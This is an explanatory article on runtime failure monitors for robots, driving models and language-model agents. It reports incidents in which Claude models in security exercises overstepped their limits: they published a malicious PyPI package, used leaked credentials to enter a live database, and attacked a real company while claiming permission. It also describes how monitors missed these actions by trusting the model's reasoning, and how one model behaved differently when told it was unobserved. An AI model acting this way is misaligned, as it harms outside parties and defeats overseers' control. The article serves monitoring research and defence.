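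Training SAFE requires labels for whether each run succeeded, but not for when it went wrong. In simulation, this version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks not in its training data. The best older method, which measures the distance to features from earlier successes and failures, had 0.74, and scores based on the model's output probabilities reached at most 0.62. SAFE also did best on a real robot arm with 13 tasks. It adds less than a millisecond per step.

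The AUROC figures use the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm after the failure counts as much as one before it. In two of the examples with a real robot arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An arm handling a pot can still stop and try again at that point, but a car needs the warning earlier. *SAFE* also does not compare its method with a trained monitor that uses only the planned actions and the arm's position. In the 2026 audit of driving models, output monitors of that type did better than internal ones.

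### Learning from successful runs

Failures are hard to collect, and no collection includes every way to drop an object. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its most reliable score uses a normalizing flow to map familiar observations to points clustered around zero. The score is the squared distance from zero to an observation's mapped point. In two dimensions, a familiar observation might map to (0.5, −1.0), which scores 1.25, and an unfamiliar one to (3.0, −2.5), which scores 15.25.

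Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms that folded towels and wiped up spills. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, so a builder who must choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

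Changed conditions caused false alarms, a familiar problem with anomaly monitors. The real robot arms sometimes started with a crumpled towel, or with a green one when the training runs had only white and grey. Some scores flagged nearly every run, including the successes, when their thresholds had been set under normal conditions. Xu and colleagues could reduce these false alarms by calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions, but this requires someone to notice the change and collect the runs.

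### Checking plans and progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, an earlier design that divides failures into erratic behaviour and lack of progress.

The monitor detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. Suppose an arm plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so they should roughly agree. If the old plan passes a cup on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the arm may hit the cup. A good controller may have two valid options, so the monitor draws many possible plans each time and compares the two groups. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

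An arm can also carry out a consistent plan that does not work, such as putting an object firmly in the wrong place. To detect this, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, the task description and the time limit, and asks whether the arm is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled arm is rarely urgent, though a car stalled on a freeway would be.

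Together, the two checks caught more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tests, 18% more than either check alone. The calibration limits false alarms from the plan comparison, but not from the vision-language model.

The FAIL-Detect paper found the plan comparison much less practical. With 256 plans per step, it took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect's own score. The plan comparison's alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished. The test left out the video check, so the result applies to only half of Sentinel.

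In all these tests, the researchers ran the arm in closed loop, but they had to let each run finish to learn whether an alarm was right. The results therefore measure detection, not how many failures the alarms would have prevented.

### Whether the stated reasoning matches the path

Some driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path. A monitor can check whether the path matches the explanation. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a common test case because they are publicly available.

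*Drive the Thoughts* examines 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a model with ten billion parameters. People first judged whether each explanation was reliable and found 50 unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there. They judged 40 of the 52 explanations for following another car to be reliable, but only 16 of the 42 for lane changes.

Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not match the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, though most mismatched paths were safe.

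Detecting a mismatch automatically requires knowledge of the road. In one case, the text said to nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane itself curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car had moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as stated. The best monitor therefore gives a language model the path's position relative to a detailed map. The table shows its results with different models as the judge:

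| Judge | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, comes close to that speed, and nearly half of its alarms were false. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

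The cars drove in closed loop in a simulator built from real recordings, but the monitor's alarms did not affect their driving. The monitor also received only explanations that people had already judged reliable, a screening step that a car on the road would have to do itself.

### Whether the path depends on the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the text and measured how far the planned path moved. They used recorded drives, so the new paths were never driven. Because even harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras, for scale:

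| Model | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |

Rewriting ORION's decision did not change its path at all, though its figures come from a different set of recordings. Removing the text affected AutoVLA more than making it wrong. The text's content affected Alpamayo 1.5 more than the other two models, but rewriting its decision still had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. In VLADriveBench, a set of CARLA tests that *Drive the Thoughts* summarises, reasoning also influenced the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION.

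Training may explain part of the difference. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's method for Alpamayo-R1 rewards agreement between reasoning and action. Manalu and colleagues report that the version of R1 they tested had not gone through reinforcement learning, the stage that uses such rewards, while Alpamayo 1.5 had. Model design also matters. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models produce text and path separately from the same image features, so nothing forces the two to agree.

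Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction each model stated, left or right, with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path agreed in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings. Alpamayo 1.5's agreed in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The measure probably overstates Alpamayo's inconsistency, because it ignores the shape of the road and would count the trash-bin example as a contradiction.

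A mismatch can still be a useful alarm when the text has no influence on the path, since it shows that two outputs of the same model disagree. But like other comparisons between sources that share their inputs, this check can miss errors common to both. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the explanation and the path can both ignore the pedestrian and still match. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths that *Drive the Thoughts* collected from hazardous scenes, five matched their explanations. To catch those, a monitor would need information from outside the model, such as an independent list of objects.

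## Applying these methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools. Suppose an online shop uses one to handle refunds, and a customer writes that an $80 pair of headphones arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, calls the payment tool to return $80, and emails the customer.

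A monitor can read the same four kinds of data from this agent as from a car. The input is the customer's message and whatever the tools return. The internal signals are the numbers the model computes while processing them. The output is text, including any written reasoning. The next tool call, such as a refund of $80 to a particular card, corresponds to the car's planned path.

Methods for agents are less mature than methods for cars. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits. AISI says monitors should detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

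### What counts as a failed refund

Everyone agrees that a collision is a failure, but people disagree about which refund decisions are failures. Suppose a shop reviews 1,000 refund decisions made by its language-model agent. It might count 12 failures if a failure is a decision that a customer complained about, 30 if it is one that broke the written policy, and 45 if it is one that a manager would have made differently.

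Each of these endpoints has a flaw. Customers rarely complain about getting too much money, so counting complaints misses most overpayments. Policy violations include exceptions that a good employee would also have made. A second manager might disagree with the first on 40 of the 1,000 decisions, which is nearly the number of failures the monitor is supposed to find.

A narrower endpoint is easier to defend. The shop could count only refunds that exceed the price paid, go to the wrong person or are issued twice, because it can verify all three from payment records. A monitor built for this endpoint won't detect unfair refusals, so the shop needs a separate measure for them.

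An agent that edits code can be judged by whether its changes pass the project's tests. This seems to be a better endpoint, but the tests cover only what someone thought to test, so a change can pass all of them and still open a security hole.

### Semantic entropy

The entropy scores used for classifiers need some adaptation for text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Refund the full $80" and "Return all $80 to the customer" mean the same thing. If a monitor treated every wording as a separate answer, ten samples with ten wordings would have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, even if they all had the same meaning.

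Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread of meanings instead. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares detection methods, sets out the steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Use a second model to test whether each answer entails each other one, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too.
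3. Put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other.
4. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers to get its share, p, and compute H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose seven of ten sampled answers approve a full refund, two approve a refund without the shipping cost, and one refuses:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would raise an alarm.

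Suppose the shop has shortened its return period but the agent still reads the old policy. All ten answers may approve a refund that the new policy forbids, in which case they form one group and the entropy is zero. Farquhar's team designed the method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily each time the model is asked, and not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

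A small sample can also miss real uncertainty. If 10% of the model's answers differ in meaning from its usual answer, ten samples will all have the usual meaning 35% of the time. With 25 samples, this falls to 7%.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 samples and applies the method to single claims, which suits long answers that mix true and false statements. For a claim such as "the parcel arrived on 3 May", a second model labels each sample as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The score is the entropy of these three groups, so it is zero when all 25 samples contradict the claim, just as it is when they all support it. A builder who uses this version should therefore count the contradictions as well.

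The main drawback is computing time. Ten answers require ten runs of the model and up to 90 entailment tests. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the amount of computation as high and proposes a statistical estimate that needs less. Still, a customer who waits an hour for a refund won't notice an extra 20 seconds, whereas a car on a freeway would travel half a kilometre in that time.

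For an agent, the monitor can sample tool calls as well as text. It collects ten proposed calls without running them and compares their tool names and arguments, such as the amount and the card. Comparing calls is simpler than comparing sentences, but two different calls can both be right. Offering a replacement and offering a refund may be equally good, just as a planner may have two good options when it can either pass a parked van or wait behind it.

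### Asking a second model

The shop could have a second, different model also decide each case and raise an alarm when the two disagree. As with two sensors, this works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results:

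| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so a disagreement check would miss those errors. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

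*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier comparison of 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, which would produce the same pattern.

Comparing two models' answers can miss more errors in refund decisions than these tests suggest. If the only options are to approve or refuse, there is just one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The comparison therefore misses every case where both are wrong, and the agreement figures above don't measure how often that happens.

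Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to this kind of judgement, in which 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted a post. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from a human's ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human, since an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Using one model to grade another has a related problem. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. It also marks a better model's correct answers as wrong when the grader itself is mistaken. A team that measures its agent's failure rate this way should first check the grader on cases that people have already graded.

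Instead of lidar, an agent often has records that a language model didn't write. For example, if a customer says a parcel never came, the courier's log may show a signature. The monitor should read that log directly, because the agent's summary of it could repeat the agent's mistake. For code, the compiler and existing tests provide similar evidence. Tests the agent wrote are weaker evidence, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

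These records can also be wrong. A courier may scan a parcel as delivered but leave it at the wrong house, and there is no second sensor there to detect the error.

### Probes and translated activations

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe, like those in the 2026 audit of driving models, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal signals as it produces a single answer. The builder computes the entropy for many questions in advance, and the probe learns which internal patterns go with high entropy. At runtime, the monitor runs the model once instead of ten times.

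This probe learned to predict semantic entropy, so it has the same limits. If the agent confidently applies the old refund policy, the true semantic entropy is zero, and a perfect probe would predict zero. A probe trained on labelled mistakes could in principle do better, but the builder would need many of them, as with RiskMonitor for driving.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns a language model's internal activity into readable text. One language model turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The principle is the same as in SelfOracle's autoencoder, except that the compressed form is a paragraph of English.

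This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but the descriptions turned out to be informative. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output did not mention one. Agents that used the tool to investigate a deliberately flawed model also did better than those using the baseline methods. Such an investigation differs from catching one wrong refund among thousands because the investigator already suspects a problem and can take hours.

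Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be made up. When studying the security incidents covered below, its researchers gave more weight to a finding if a second internal tool pointed to the same concept.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into internal monitors, which read a model's activations. As models improve, they do more of their work without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey argues that these changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy internal monitors.

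Before committing to internal access for the refund agent, a builder should apply the incremental-value test from driving. The test should measure how much internal access improves failure detection over a strong monitor that reads the customer's message, the records, the agent's text and the proposed call.

### Rules before a tool call

The path checker is the method from driving that transfers most directly to agents. An agent's next action is a short, structured request, so software can check it against a rule before it runs.

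*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Before every transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user's confirmation. This lets the usual payment through but holds a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob until the user confirms it.

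A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to call the refund tool.
- **Condition:** the amount exceeds the price paid, or the shop has already refunded the order.
- **Response:** stop the call.

*AgentSpec* offers three other responses: asking the user, running a preset action, and having the language model re-examine its plan. A rule that checks refunds should take the price from the order database rather than the agent's own summary. If the summary is wrong, the rule can approve a wrong refund, just as a path checker can approve an unsafe path when the perception system measures a gap incorrectly.

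Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules stopped 333 of these programs. Of the 89 that got through, 58 were in two categories and didn't contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules stopped 91%. Most of the other 31 had flaws that leak secrets indirectly, a category in which the rules stopped only 3 of 25 programs.

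The researchers then inspected the 333 stopped programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. That share would be much higher in ordinary use, because every instruction in this test was meant to be risky.

They also tested a simulated household robot. One rule let it pour water only on listed objects that can safely get wet, such as houseplants. With the rules on, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The checks took milliseconds.

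These results are best cases, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks. In a fairer test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, and the researchers applied them to the rest. These rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot hazards. For a driving system, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while existing hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

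A learned checker can cover cases for which nobody wrote a precise rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one in its auto mode. A classifier reads each proposed action that no explicit rule allows and blocks it if it matches a written description of forbidden actions. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocked actions in a row, the software asks the user what to do.

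### Pausing, undoing and asking a person

A car that stops is still in the road, and a bad manoeuvre can't be taken back. An agent often has better options:

| Response | What it needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before the next call | A state that is safe to leave | The agent is halfway through a change |
| Undo recent steps | A record of each step and a way to reverse it | Money, an email or private data has already gone out |
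| Continue with read-only tools | Tools that separate reading from writing | Reading itself exposes private data |
| Ask a person | Someone with time and the original records | Many cases arrive at once |

Pausing during a refund usually does little harm, since the customer only waits longer. But an agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database may leave half of them in each, and the shop can't take orders until someone repairs the data. Databases have a standard solution that cars lack, called a transaction, which either completes a group of changes or cancels them all.

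A builder can also create time to undo a mistake. Suppose slower checks find 60% of wrong refunds within ten minutes and 90% within an hour. If the shop pays refunds at once, it has to ask customers to return any money sent by mistake. If it holds every payment for an hour, it can cancel 90% of the wrong ones before any money moves. Holding the payment is similar to a vehicle's planner keeping an escape path open, but here the delay does almost no harm.

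The order of steps matters for the same reason. The agent should email "your refund is on its way" last, because if the email goes out before the hold ends, the shop can still cancel the payment but the customer has already been told to expect it.

An agent that refers cases to a person has the same capacity problem as a Waymo car that calls a remote assistant. If the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and refers 5% of them to a reviewer, at three minutes each, the reviews take five hours. A faulty batch of headphones could raise the share to 15% and the review time to 15 hours. Unlike stopped cars, waiting refunds don't block one another, so most of them can wait until the next day.

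The person also needs to see the original evidence. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, "item arrived broken, within return period", will probably approve the request. Even when asked directly about the evidence, a person can answer incorrectly, as the remote assistant in Austin did by answering "No" about the school bus.

### When models treated the real internet as a simulation

The systems, accounts and data that an agent may use are something like its operational design domain. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models went outside that domain.

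All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

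The tool results contained strong evidence that the model was working with real systems. When the researchers showed each result to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, the copies labelled 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

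This suggests using a separate copy of the model as a monitor that sees each tool result on its own, which would take little compute. Before relying on it, a builder would have to measure how often it mislabels simulated results as real. This transcript contains only real results, so a monitor that labeled everything real would score 100% on it.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run, adding signs that the system was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Telling the model explicitly, in one line, that the host was on the public internet worked much better. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way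 to do it.

Reminders about which systems were in scope worked too, but the effect faded quickly:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A single instruction at the start of a long task is weak protection. A rule that runs before each risky tool call could remind the agent of the limits set in that instruction, or block the call.

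Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one, downloading user records and deleting an account. When the researchers paused the run and asked, it said in 89% of cases that the company was real, but in 75% it also said it had permission. In replays, a record showing that the company's web address was years old made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays that touched the real system from about 69% to 23%, and most of those remaining only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

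In this case the model had already recognised the system as real, so a detector that distinguishes real systems from simulated ones would not have helped. The missing check was for permission, which software can verify without a language model by comparing every outgoing connection with a list of approved addresses. According to Anthropic, the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

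The fallback can fail too, as it did in the fourth incident, so builders should test the stop command as carefully as the alarm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another configuration error kept the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times and eventually broke into an outside party's machine.

Blocking internet access can't be the only safeguard, since many agents need it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

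### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, including the auto-mode classifier and an offline monitor. The offline monitor is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
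| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident |

The share was 1% because the offline monitor relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share rose to about 50%. The monitor had failed along with the model because it depended on the model's account of the situation.

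Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, however. For the internal research model, the monitor flagged only passages in which the model wrote about the harm it had caused, and nothing in its actions or their results. The monitor would probably have missed that incident without the reasoning. A builder could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate an alarm from either version, but this would produce more false alarms.

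Auto mode asks the user a question after three blocked actions in a row. If each action had the same independent chance of being blocked, this would take an average of about 7 actions in the Mythos 5 case, 11 in the Opus 4.7 case and 3,100 in the third case. The real delays would differ, because Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which auto mode also blocked. But at the third case's block rate of 7%, the rule gives hardly any protection. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

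Another set of classifiers, which block hacking in Anthropic's public products, flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript. Many of these turns came before the models reached the internet. The exercise itself was hacking, so the classifiers flagged the assigned task as well as the departure from it. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in security exercises because they raise too many alarms there.

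### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Engineers can test a car's monitor in a simulator because the car's software doesn't drive more recklessly when the road is simulated. An agent, however, can behave worse when it concludes that its situation isn't real. Anthropic rebuilt the security exercise as a simulation and ran it with several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run that the researchers reviewed, the model had treated some part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right. The rates therefore don't show how often the models would act this way on the real internet. The tests also used an automated examiner that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

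Unlike driving conditions such as fog, a model may also respond to being monitored. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13% when they did not.

An agent's successive steps also affect one another more strongly than successive camera frames do. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame gets a new image a tenth of a second later, with the pedestrian still in it. An agent's earlier text, however, becomes part of its next input. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out, around action 1,400. A monitor that questions the agent should therefore ask early, or question a copy that hasn't read the earlier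 steps.

Searching for past failures is easier with agents than with cars, because a company can keep an agent's complete text and tool calls, while a car can save only a small part of its sensor data. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

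The reviewer and the agents came from the same family of models, so they may misjudge the same cases. People can check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, but serious incidents are so rare that people can learn little from a small one. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 276,000 transcripts and find no incidents to support a claim that Claude had overlooked fewer than 100 among the 9.2 million.
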